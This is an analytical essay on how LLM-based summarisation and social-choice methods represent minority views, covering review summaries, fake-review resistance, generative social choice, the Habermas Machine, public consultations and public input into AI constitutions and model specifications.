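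The split between the critics disappears in the third stage. The prompt describes each verdict as either 1 for favourable or 0 for unfavourable. In its worked example, a script with a 0 becomes "The script lacks depth and coherence." A script that seven critics liked and three disliked gets the same 1 as a script that all ten liked, so the model's input doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Only an exact tie produces an average of 0.5, and the prompt includes no instructions for wording it.

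This makes the contrast scores hard to trust. The contrasts in the merged summaries are typically between aspects, such as strong visuals and a weak plot, and GPT-4.1 may have counted these as disagreements between critics. For the film *The Words*, GPT-5's merged summary described the performances as "committed". Its summary from the full reviews said that they received "some praise", which suggests that not every critic was impressed.

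A different rule, called minimax, would protect the three critics. It minimises the largest distance from any one person instead of the total distance. Somebody is at a distance of 1 from either verdict, so "good" and "bad" tie. But they would also tie if 99 critics liked the script and one didn't.

Minimax can also produce an opinion that nobody holds. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two friends want to buy someone a book and a dinner, and a third wants to buy neither. Adding up the distances leads to buying both, which leaves the third friend very unhappy. Minimax leads to buying one, so everybody gives up one thing. That is a reasonable compromise for presents, but if two critics praise a film's script and pacing and a third pans both, the same rule produces a summary in which one is good and the other bad, a view none of them expressed.

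A summary can report that people disagree, whereas friends choosing a present have to settle on one plan. A sentence such as "Seven of ten critics praised the script" requires only counting, and it preserves the split that both rules discard. The useful parts of the system are therefore extracting each critic's opinions and separating counting from writing. A simple improvement would be to pass the counts to the writing model.

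### Protecting rare views and resisting fakes

The choice between the two rules matters even more when some reviews are fake. By definition, a majority operator makes any view the group's view if it is repeated enough times, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A seller who can afford enough fake reviews can therefore decide the result. Minimax removes the advantage of repetition, but it gives one fake review as much influence as 99 honest ones.

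Summaries that give similar reviews less weight have the same problem. Suppose 20 honest customers complain about a speaker's battery and the seller buys 40 reviews that praise it. Suppose also that 70 honest customers praise the sound and a competitor plants one complaint that it crackles. The table shows the balance between praise and complaints for each feature if m reviews that make the same point have a combined weight of m, √m or 1.

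| Combined weight of m similar reviews | Bought praise against honest complaints | Honest praise against the planted complaint |
|---|---|---|
| m | 2 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| √m | 1.4 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Moving down the table gives less weight to the bought reviews, but also to the 70 honest customers who agree with each other, and more weight to the competitor's single complaint. In Zhai and Ching's main test, fake reviews were only slightly more alike than authentic five-star ones, so a discount large enough to defeat a campaign of fake reviews would weaken honest agreement almost as much.

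Guaranteeing space to rare views gives fake reviewers another way to manipulate a summary. Suppose a summary mentions any safety complaint that appears in at least one review. If 1% of reviewers would report a particular fault, a summary of 100 reviews has a 63% chance of mentioning it. But a competitor can also plant a false safety claim by buying one $25 speaker and reviewing it. Requiring three mentions raises the competitor's cost to $75, but it also cuts the real fault's chance of reaching the summary to 8%. The minimum group size in voting-theory guarantees likewise makes false claims more expensive to plant but excludes the smallest groups.

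The conflict is sharpest when the system judges reviews only by their text. Standard belief merging treats all sources as equally reliable, but other versions give them different weights. If five of the seven critics who praised the script had accounts that looked recruited, and each was given a weight of one tenth, the total distance for "bad" would fall from 7 to 2.5. The distance for "good" would still be 3, so "bad" would win. On a shopping site, the weights could come from purchase records and from networks of reviewers who repeatedly review the same products. Ten strangers whose speakers overheated may use the same words, but they are unlikely to have reviewed the same other products, so their warning would be protected as long as the weights were accurate.

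Screening praise more strictly than complaints also eases the conflict. Feng and Jiang (2025), in *SUMFORU*, removed reviews with more than three stars if nobody had voted them helpful, but kept critical reviews without such votes. They wanted to remove low-effort comments and didn't test whether the rule removes fake reviews. Such a rule also removes honest praise too recent to have any votes.

### Counts, links and separate dissent

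A summary can also let readers judge the balance of opinion themselves by stating counts, linking each claim to the reviews behind it, and showing dissenting views separately. There seems to be almost no research on whether these features help readers. Boytsov and colleagues report a large online A/B test of their system, but a test of a whole system can't show what each feature contributes.

The strongest case is for including counts. A shopper learns much more from "ten of 100 reviewers report overheating" than from "some report overheating", and the psychological research behind frequency prompting suggests that people handle such numbers well. However, the summary needs counts for specific problems, not just overall totals. Llama 70B's summary gave totals of four positive and four negative reviews, but used only "some reviewers" for problems such as slow water flow. The denominator matters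 too. If only 25 of the 100 speaker reviews mention charging, "ten of the 25 who mention charging" is as true as "ten of 100 reviewers" but sounds far more alarming.

Feng and Jiang object that raw statistics take effort to read and that presenting every view is inefficient. They prefer a summary written for a particular shopper, with a score from 1 to 10 for how well the product suits that person. In their user test, three people ranked four versions of the summary for ten cases, and the final version came first 80% of the time. All four versions were tailored to the shopper, so the test didn't compare tailoring with showing counts or a full range of views. A tailored summary could also leave out the overheating if the shopper's profile doesn't mention charging the speaker overnight.

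To provide links, the system must record where each opinion came from. Häglund and Björklund (2025) use LLMs to extract "opinion units", each of which combines an aspect, a sentiment and a supporting excerpt from the review. They found that LLMs do this accurately after seeing a few examples. The main errors were excerpts with too little context and statements of fact labelled as opinions. Missing context can change the meaning of a complaint, for instance if the excerpt includes "it got very hot" but leaves out "after a day on the beach". *MOSAIC* (Singh and Choudhari, 2026) describes a theme-first pipeline for the travel company Viator that also bases its summary on extracted opinions.

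A link from a summary to a review proves only that somebody wrote the quoted words. Hardly anyone else may have made the same claim, and the review may be fake. If ten reviews report overheating, linking to all ten is better than linking to the most vivid one, because readers can see how many there are and whether they look independent.

Showing dissent separately keeps it from getting lost in the general verdict or taking up too much of the main paragraph. In the Amazon summary where four reviewers' criticism took up about a third of the text, a separate line saying "Four reviewers found it hard to use" would have been more accurate. The speaker's summary could praise the sound and then add, "Safety: ten of 100 reviewers report overheating while charging." A planted claim would be just as prominent there, so the line needs both the count and the links.

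## Choosing statements that represent every large group

A summary that lists dissenting views separately still needs a rule for which ones to include. One rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The system publishes a few statements, each written as one person's complete view, instead of blending all the opinions into one paragraph, and it guarantees that no group above a certain size is ignored. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with an LLM.

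They treat the statements as candidates for a small committee. Unlike in an ordinary election, any statement somebody could write is a candidate, and nobody has voted on most of them, so the LLM has to write the candidates and predict how people would vote.

### Two questions for the model

The first kind of question, a discriminative query, is how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In the second, a generative query, the model receives a set of people and a number r, and has to produce the statement whose r-th highest rating from those people is as high as possible. If r is 1, the answer is the statement that gets the highest rating from any one person. If r is the number of people in the set, the answer is the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible.

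To represent n people with k statements, the procedure repeats three steps:

1. It asks for the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. It adds that statement to the list and predicts how each remaining person would rate it.
3. It assigns the statement to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.

After k rounds everybody has a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that the list then satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let uᵢ(α) be person i's rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement assigned to that person. The condition requires an assignment, with people divided as evenly as possible among the statements, for which there is no group S, statement α and rating θ such that:

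|S| ≥ n/k, with uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

If at least n/k people would all rate the same statement θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate θ or higher.

The proof is about the round in which the procedure first sets aside a member of such a group. The whole group remained at the start of that round, so the model could have chosen the group's preferred statement, which at least n/k people rate at θ or above. Because the model chose the best statement available, everyone assigned to the chosen statement, including that member, must also rate it at θ or above.

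This argument assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly and can process everyone's opinions at once. If it can process the opinions of only an eighth of the people at a time, the number of questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of people. Fish and colleagues think real opinions are more orderly than this worst case. If opinions vary in a limited number of ways, random samples are almost certain to be enough, and their size doesn't depend on how many people take part.

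### A hundred people and five statements

Suppose that 100 people comment on a plan to close a high street to cars. Of these, 45 want it closed every day, 20 want it closed only at weekends, 20 want it kept open, and 15 want free buses instead. On a scale from 0 to 6, everyone would give a 6 to a statement of their own view and a 1 to a statement of any other. With five statements, n/k is 20, and the procedure might run like this:

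| Round | People left | Statement | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Close the street every day | 20 supporters |
| 2 | 80 | Close it every day, in different words | 20 more supporters |
| 3 | 60 | Close it at weekends | The 20 who want this |
| 4 | 40 | Keep it open | The 20 opponents |
| 5 | 20 | Close it, but run free buses | 5 supporters and the 15 who want buses |

Each group of 20 has a claim to a statement and gets one, but the 15 people who want buses are too few to have a claim. In the last round, the model looks for a statement that none of the remaining 20 people dislikes, so it would choose a compromise that they all rate at 3 over a statement about buses that five of them rate at 1. If five of the supporters had wanted buses instead, the bus group would have had 20 members and a claim to its own statement.

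Another weakness of the guarantee is that it protects only one member of each group. If one opponent would also give the weekend statement a 6, the procedure could assign it to that person. The condition would then be met for the opponents, because one of them has a statement they rate highly, and the other 19 would be too few to claim a statement of their own.

If ten out of 100 reviewers complained that their portable speakers overheated, the list would need ten statements to guarantee that group representation. The guarantee ignores how serious a complaint is.

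### The price of a place

A guarantee for every large group also covers large groups of fake participants. If 25 of them join the 100 people in the high street example, the threshold n/k rises from 20 to 125/5 = 25. The fake participants then have a claim to a statement, and the two honest groups of 20 lose theirs.

With h honest participants, the number of fakes needed is h/(k − 1), rounded up. The last column of the table shows their cost at $19.37 each, the earlier estimate for a fake review of a $25 speaker.

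| Statements | Smallest honest group with a claim, among 100 people | Fakes needed for a place | Cost as fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | $484 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | $232 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | $116 |

A longer list protects smaller minorities, but it also reduces the number of fake participants needed to win a place on it. Even fewer are needed if they join a real group. The 15 people who want free buses would need only seven fake supporters, because 22 is more than a fifth of 107. The guarantee therefore depends on a reliable check of who takes part.

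### A pilot on abortion

Fish and colleagues ran a pilot in August 2024, which they describe in a later version of their paper. They recruited 110 Americans online, removed four submissions that appeared to be written by an LLM and two that showed almost no effort, and selected a sample of 100 that matched the population by gender and vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants answered questions about abortion in their own words and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

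GPT-4o then answered both kinds of query. It wrote good statements for groups of people who already agreed but was poor at finding those groups, so the researchers used clustering software to form them. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements.

A new sample of 100 people rated all ten statements. For each list, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

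| | Procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or better | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

The last row gives the number of people who would all rate the same statement from the other list higher than any of them rates their own. A group of 20 would have broken the guarantee, so neither list failed, but each was tested against only five alternatives.

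The 84% is impressive, but the researchers chose the assignments after seeing the ratings, which raises the scores of both lists. The procedure's advantage over a single prompt was also small. Abortion is in one respect an easier test than a local planning dispute would be, because an LLM's training data includes a great deal about how Americans divide on it.

Three of the procedure's five statements were nearly identical defences of legal abortion. That was proportional, since about 60 of the 100 original participants had as their favourite one of the two example statements closest to this view. But about eight people preferred a limit after the first trimester, and they were too few to get a statement of their own. The list from the single prompt did include a statement in favour of a time limit.

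So balanced representation brings back the repetition that Li and colleagues criticised in proportional summaries. Dropping the requirement to divide people evenly gives ordinary justified representation, which lets one statement stand for any number of people. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, object that this can mislead. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with two statements of equal length satisfies the ordinary condition but makes the sides look equal. Printing "nine people" and "one person" beside the statements would solve this without repeating the majority opinion.

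Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, kept the even division but added a rule against choosing several statements that the same people approve of. They tested it on data from Remesh, a platform where participants vote on each other's statements and software estimates the missing votes. No selection method was best on every measure, but theirs offered the best compromise between proportionality and variety in lists of up to about five statements.

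### A budget of words

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. A group that makes up a tenth of the participants controls a tenth of the words, so small groups can have short statements instead of none. In a 100-word summary of the 100 speaker reviews, the ten customers with the fault could have the nine-word statement "Ten reviewers report that the speaker overheated while charging". In a 20-word summary, they could still have "It overheats." A small group of fake reviewers could also get a short statement this way.

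The researchers tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE scored between 3.39 and 3.87 on a 1-to-6 scale, compared with 2.75 to 3.10 for a single prompt containing the same texts. The researchers also checked 100 alternative statements for each dataset. Between 5% and 19% of these revealed a group that PROSE had failed to represent, compared with 13% to 65% for the single prompt.

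GPT-4o, rather than actual reviewers or residents, estimated the scores for these results, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used to predict ratings. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two prompts' predictions had a fairly low correlation, which makes the test more independent but also suggests that at least one of the prompts predicts people's opinions poorly. PROSE also takes a lot of computation, processing between 9.6 and 25.4 million input tokens per dataset for at most 80 people.

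### One statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's mediator, is designed to produce one statement for the whole group instead of several. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), British participants, usually in groups of five, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted statements and the participants ranked them. They then criticised the winner in writing, and the system produced revised versions for them to rank.

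The machine consists of two versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, trained on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups. The larger model learned to write statements from examples that earlier participants had rated highly. The smaller one learned from their rankings to predict which statements a person would prefer. For each draft that participants see, the larger model writes 16 candidates, the smaller one predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner from these predicted rankings.

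The Schulze method compares candidate statements in pairs. A statement that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins. If there is no such statement, the method uses chains of pairwise victories. Tessler and colleagues chose it because near-identical statements don't split the vote with it.

In a comparison of the system with human mediators, 75 groups of six each had one member act as mediator, with training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The system's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The test doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator, and neither the system nor the human mediators could revise their statements after criticism.

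The machine's mediation also brought people's views closer together. In the first main group of participants, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no such change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views shifted similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation rather than from AI. The same team found similar results with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

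### What happened to minorities

The earlier finding that revised statements gave minorities extra weight comes from comparing the minority's average share of the group (29%) with the average weight of its opinions, which was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Software calculated these weights by placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", so they measure which way a statement leaned, not whether it included the minority's reasons. Outside raters found the machine better than human mediators at capturing the majority's view but no different at including the minority's.

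Participants moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments, or people may have just gone along with it. The rankings and ratings can't show which.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that an average doesn't protect any particular minority, and that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. If three people in a group of five rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two hate it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) averages ratings in a simulation with AI agents acting as lawmakers, but averaging can also let a majority override a minority. A statement that three people rate at 6 and two at 0 averages 3.6, so it beats one that all five rate at 3.

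Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, which gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group T can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set's share of all the alternatives is greater than:

1 − |T|/n

Two people out of five could therefore block a statement if they preferred the same ten of the 16 candidates to it, since 10/16 is more than 3/5. Chooi and colleagues give the example of an LLM that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Under the Schulze method, the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto rule, any two people in 100 could block it if they preferred all the neutral statements.

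The veto depends on which statements the model tends to write, because those are the alternatives a group has to prefer in order to use it. So far, Chooi and colleagues have tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people.

Other critics question the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people have less chance to build relationships when they talk privately with a machine. On consensus, they reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may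 endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the system highlight disagreement.

### A joint decision or a record of disagreement

A common statement is useful when a group has to adopt a single text, such as a contract or a jury's verdict. The council in the high street example can't both close the street and keep it open, and a list of five statements wouldn't be enough for it to decide. A mediator might find that most people would accept closing the street from ten to four, with free buses, a plan nobody had proposed at the start.

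The same statement can mislead someone outside the group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing it. A councillor who reads "Residents support limited closure" may not realise that 20 of them wanted no closure at all and accepted the wording as the least bad option. A list would show the councillor that these residents exist and why they object.

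A list suits reviews better because shoppers don't have to agree on anything. The 70 people who like a speaker's sound don't need to compromise with the ten whose speakers overheated. Public decisions can use both methods, first a list to show where people disagree, then a mediator to look for proposals that more people can accept, and finally a vote.

The methods also differ in what fake participants can achieve. With 100 honest participants, it takes 101 fakes to be sure of controlling the single statement chosen by the Schulze method, compared with 25 for one place on a list of five. The veto rule protects honest minorities from a hostile majority, but it would also let 25 fakes among 125 people block any statement by claiming to prefer the same 81% of the alternatives to it.

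### Where wrong predictions do damage

Both methods depend on a model's predictions of what people would approve of. In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

When choosing a list of statements, the most harmful mistake is to overestimate how much people like a statement that doesn't reflect their views. The procedure then counts them as represented and sets them aside, which can leave the rest of their group below the threshold. Readers couldn't detect this from the published list. Random errors might partly cancel out, but a model that predicts people's opinions from their general politics would be repeatedly wrong about those with unusual combinations of views.

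Boehmer and colleagues calculate how much errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose that predicted ratings are wrong by at most β, and that the model's statements get at least a fraction γ of the support that the best possible statement would. If these are the only errors, a group must be 1/γ times as large to be covered, and the guaranteed rating falls by 2β. With γ at 0.8 and β at 1, a group in the high street example would need 25 people instead of 20, and a guaranteed rating of 6 ("exceptionally") would drop to 4 ("very well"). They prove that no procedure can avoid the loss of 2β in the worst case, though their simulations usually did much better.

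In the Habermas Machine, a wrong prediction can eliminate a good statement before anyone reads it. If a group is split three to two between the leading candidates, one such error can reverse the result. Participants can correct some mistakes when they rank the remaining drafts and criticise the winner, but they can't restore an eliminated statement.

Fish and colleagues suggest a similar check for lists. Participants would vote on the model's statements and on each other's, and the organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a large group that the list had ignored. This would catch many wrong predictions, as long as somebody had written a statement the missing group could support. Participants would also have to come back and read the statements. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on such systems and proposes AI representatives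 to deliberate on people's behalf. If those representatives also voted in the check, it would depend on the same kind of prediction it was meant to test.

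## Public consultations and the values given to AI systems

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and invites comments before it decides. The UK government runs about 600 of these a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). AI companies now ask the public in similar ways how their models should behave. In both cases, the people who decide may read a summary and only a few of the original answers.

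The evidence from product reviews carries over unevenly. The finding that LLM summaries represent minority views less well needs little adjustment, because DeliberationBank's participants were already writing about matters such as tariffs. The findings on tone and fake reviews depend more on how shopping sites work, and consultations differ from those in several ways:

- There is no star rating to check the summary against. Some consultations include yes-or-no questions, but the answers count positions, not the reasons behind them.
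- Fake reviews pay off through many small sales, whereas fake comments aim at one decision that may be worth millions. Honest campaigns look different too. If 5,000 members of a charity send the same letter, the identical wording isn't a sign of fraud.
- Organisers can sometimes check identity more strictly than a shop can. A council can limit a survey to registered residents, and a research company can recruit the participants itself. But many consultations accept comments from anyone.
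- Governments have legal duties that don't depend on numbers. American agencies have to respond to significant comments even if only one person makes the point. British public bodies must consider responses conscientiously, and must have due regard to equality for people with protected characteristics, such as disability, race and religion.

A government that summarises only the most common themes could fail to meet these duties, whereas a shop that does the same may annoy some customers.

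### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments before the decision. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

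The fakes came from both sides, and about 8.5 million of them supported the repeal. Large internet providers had paid marketing firms more than $4 million to gather comments, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), although the investigation found no evidence that the providers knew about the fraud. The firms attracted people with prizes and free offers, then used their identities on comments those people hadn't written. On the other side, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The investigators also found half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021).

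The marketing firms' fee was about 50 cents per comment. The earlier estimate for a fake review of a $25 speaker was $19.37, nearly 40 times as much. Commenting on a regulation doesn't require a purchase, which is the largest cost of a fake review.

The fake comments may not have changed the FCC's decision, since its chairman already favoured repeal, but they made the comments almost useless as a measure of opinion. About 8.5 million fakes supported repeal and 9.3 million opposed it, which leaves roughly 4.2 million genuine comments. The full set would have been 61% against repeal if every genuine commenter had opposed it and 58% in favour if every one had supported it, so even a perfectly accurate summary would have described a divided public in either case.

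Nobody needed an LLM to do this in 2017. Today an LLM could word every fake comment differently, so a search for duplicates would catch fewer of them. The organisers would have to confirm each comment with its supposed sender. Checking only that the sender exists would not be enough, because the marketing firms used real people's names.

### Consult and the rare themes

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK government, built Consult to analyse consultations. The tool's first live test was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as botox and lip fillers. The consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

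The Consult pipeline first finds themes across all the responses to each question and condenses them into a short list. Four officials revised these lists over several rounds. An LLM then assigned each response to one or more themes, and six reviewers corrected its choices.

Makinson and colleagues scored the agreement for each response with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and R is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had found. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, P is 1, R is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses. In an earlier test on other data, comparing two human reviewers' themes gave an F1 of 0.81, and the reviewers chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

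By that comparison, Consult agrees with a person almost as much as another person would. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own, and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. People in that position tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so the score probably overstates how often they would have chosen the same themes on their own.

The BBC reported in *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* that officials called the results "nearly identical" to those of humans. That fairly describes the order of the themes. On four of the six questions, only one theme moved more than two places, and on the other two none did. The counts changed more. The figures below show this for the three most common and three least common themes on the second question. The last column is calculated from how many times reviewers added each theme.

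| Theme | Consult's count | Count after review | Share of the final mentions that Consult found |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 277 | 329 | 79% |
| A | 318 | 250 | 94% |
| C | 109 | 142 | 75% |
| I | 16 | 21 | 62% |
| H | 11 | 12 | 92% |
| J | 6 | 10 | 50% |

Consult found 81% of the mentions of the five most common themes and 70% of the mentions of the other five. The numbers are small and theme H is an exception, but the gap is in the direction expected from research on minority views. A ranking doesn't show these missed mentions, because theme J comes last whether six people raise it or ten. Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on the order of themes than on exact counts. That is reasonable for the main arguments, but not for a rare injury that a clinic's patients report.

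A larger loss happened before the LLM assigned any themes. Reviewers marked 793 responses as "Other", the label for a point missing from the list of themes, while Consult used it only 47 times. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or just to record a negative attitude. But they later said that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list, so these were lost when Consult and the officials shortened it. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

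Another problem was that one theme merged all the protected characteristics. Officials split it into a separate theme for each. Otherwise, the counts would not have shown whether people were worried about disabled patients or religious ones, which is the kind of detail the equality duty calls for.

The officials found revising the themes exhausting and said they would rather not check every response in future. If they stop, they will save time but lose the corrections that revealed these errors. Outsiders could still do some checking, since the Scottish Government published the responses of everyone who gave permission, according to its page on the *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

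### Summaries backed by votes

Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted, collects votes as well as comments. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that set the groups apart and statements that all the groups support. The votes partly make up for the lack of a star rating, because anyone can check a claim in the summary against the vote count for the relevant statement.

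Analysts used to spend dozens of hours turning the results of one discussion into a report. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's model Claude to summarize the results of a 2018 discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of 65,000 residents took part. They judged that the summaries matched their own analysis, but one contained a serious ambiguity. It said a group had "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which a mayor might read as a lack of concern. Small and colleagues suggest the clearer wording that the group mostly agreed with statements expressing concern.

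Their paper is an early account of the risks in this field. They warned that LLMs can invent details and that political bias in training data can affect what a summary emphasises. They also worried that adding LLM-written consensus statements to a discussion could bring back majority rule, which Polis tries to avoid by looking for agreement across groups.

Small and colleagues' strongest warning was against predicting people's opinions instead of asking for them. They reject this outright, partly because it could consistently misrepresent people whose views don't follow the usual ideological patterns. Organisers might be tempted to do it because an LLM that saw how someone had voted on some statements could estimate the chance that they would agree with another, and its estimates were almost perfectly calibrated. When it put the chance at 90%, people agreed about 90% of the time.

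In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, AI agents representing lawmakers produced joint statements with a richer range of views than official party communications, but the improvement was mostly among parties on the left and in the centre. If such agents represented a whole parliament, they would convey some voters' views more fully than others'.

Small and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to show short summaries to the people they describe and ask for corrections. The other is to have an LLM score how well the summary represents each comment, so that a human editor can look at the worst cases. DeliberationBank's researchers later built scoring software of this kind. A consultation could use it to correct a summary before publication as well as to grade one afterwards.

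### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write one on Polis. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The process narrowed these opinions at four points.

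The first was recruitment. The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given confused answers in a pilot.

Moderators then cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 could not report anything. Models that work as agents with access to email now can, so whether they should has become a real policy question.

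Next, the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC). If P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a member of group g agrees with statement s, the score multiplies these chances across all the groups:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

Polis's software found two groups. A statement scores 0.74 if 86% of each group supports it, and 0.48 if 95% of one group and 50% of the other support it. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

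Huang and colleagues kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at an agreement score of 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two would be comparable in training. The length of Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how much agreement a public rule needed. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below the cutoff.

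With this cutoff, a rule that one group supports unanimously still fails if less than 72.3% of the other group agrees. Each group therefore has something close to a veto, but can't secure a rule that matters mainly to its own members. Generative social choice instead guarantees every large group a statement, even if everyone else dislikes it.

Smaller minorities have neither protection. If 50 members of a group of 500 object to a statement that everyone else in the group supports, the group's agreement is still 90%. With 95% support in the other group, the statement scores 0.86 and easily passes.

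The scores are also too imprecise to justify three decimal places. Statements received about 140 votes on average, or 70 from each group if the votes were spread evenly. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, chance could move its score by about 0.1 in either direction, enough to put many statements on the wrong side of the cutoff.

In the fourth step, the researchers combined similar statements by hand so that a repeated idea wouldn't count more in training. For example, they merged a call for "thoughtful and truthful answers" and one for information given "in an honest manner" into a single principle. As a result, the finished constitution doesn't show how many people asked for honesty.

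A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on language and maths. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. The results therefore show that a public constitution can produce a good model, but not that the model behaves as the 1,002 people wanted.

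### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model based on GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

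That average could hide a minority who mostly disagreed. If nine-tenths of participants agreed with the model 85% of the time and the other tenth only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI also notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Part of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec's text.

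The company looked for changes in two ways: a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and an AI model proposed amendments and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this preference.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so its proposals left out minority views. Its staff then reviewed the proposals and could reject even popular ones. They did not adopt changes to allow political content tailored to particular audiences or erotica for adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI's reasons for caution included the risk of mass manipulation, which people judging one answer at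 a time had no reason to consider. There is a good case for such a review, but it means the public gave advice and OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### Eighty thousand interviews

The largest of these exercises used an AI system at nearly every stage. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 70 languages during one week of December 2025. Claude also sorted their answers into categories and picked out quotations. Anthropic says the results inform how it builds Claude. This is a looser connection than in Collective Constitutional AI, where the public's statements became training rules.

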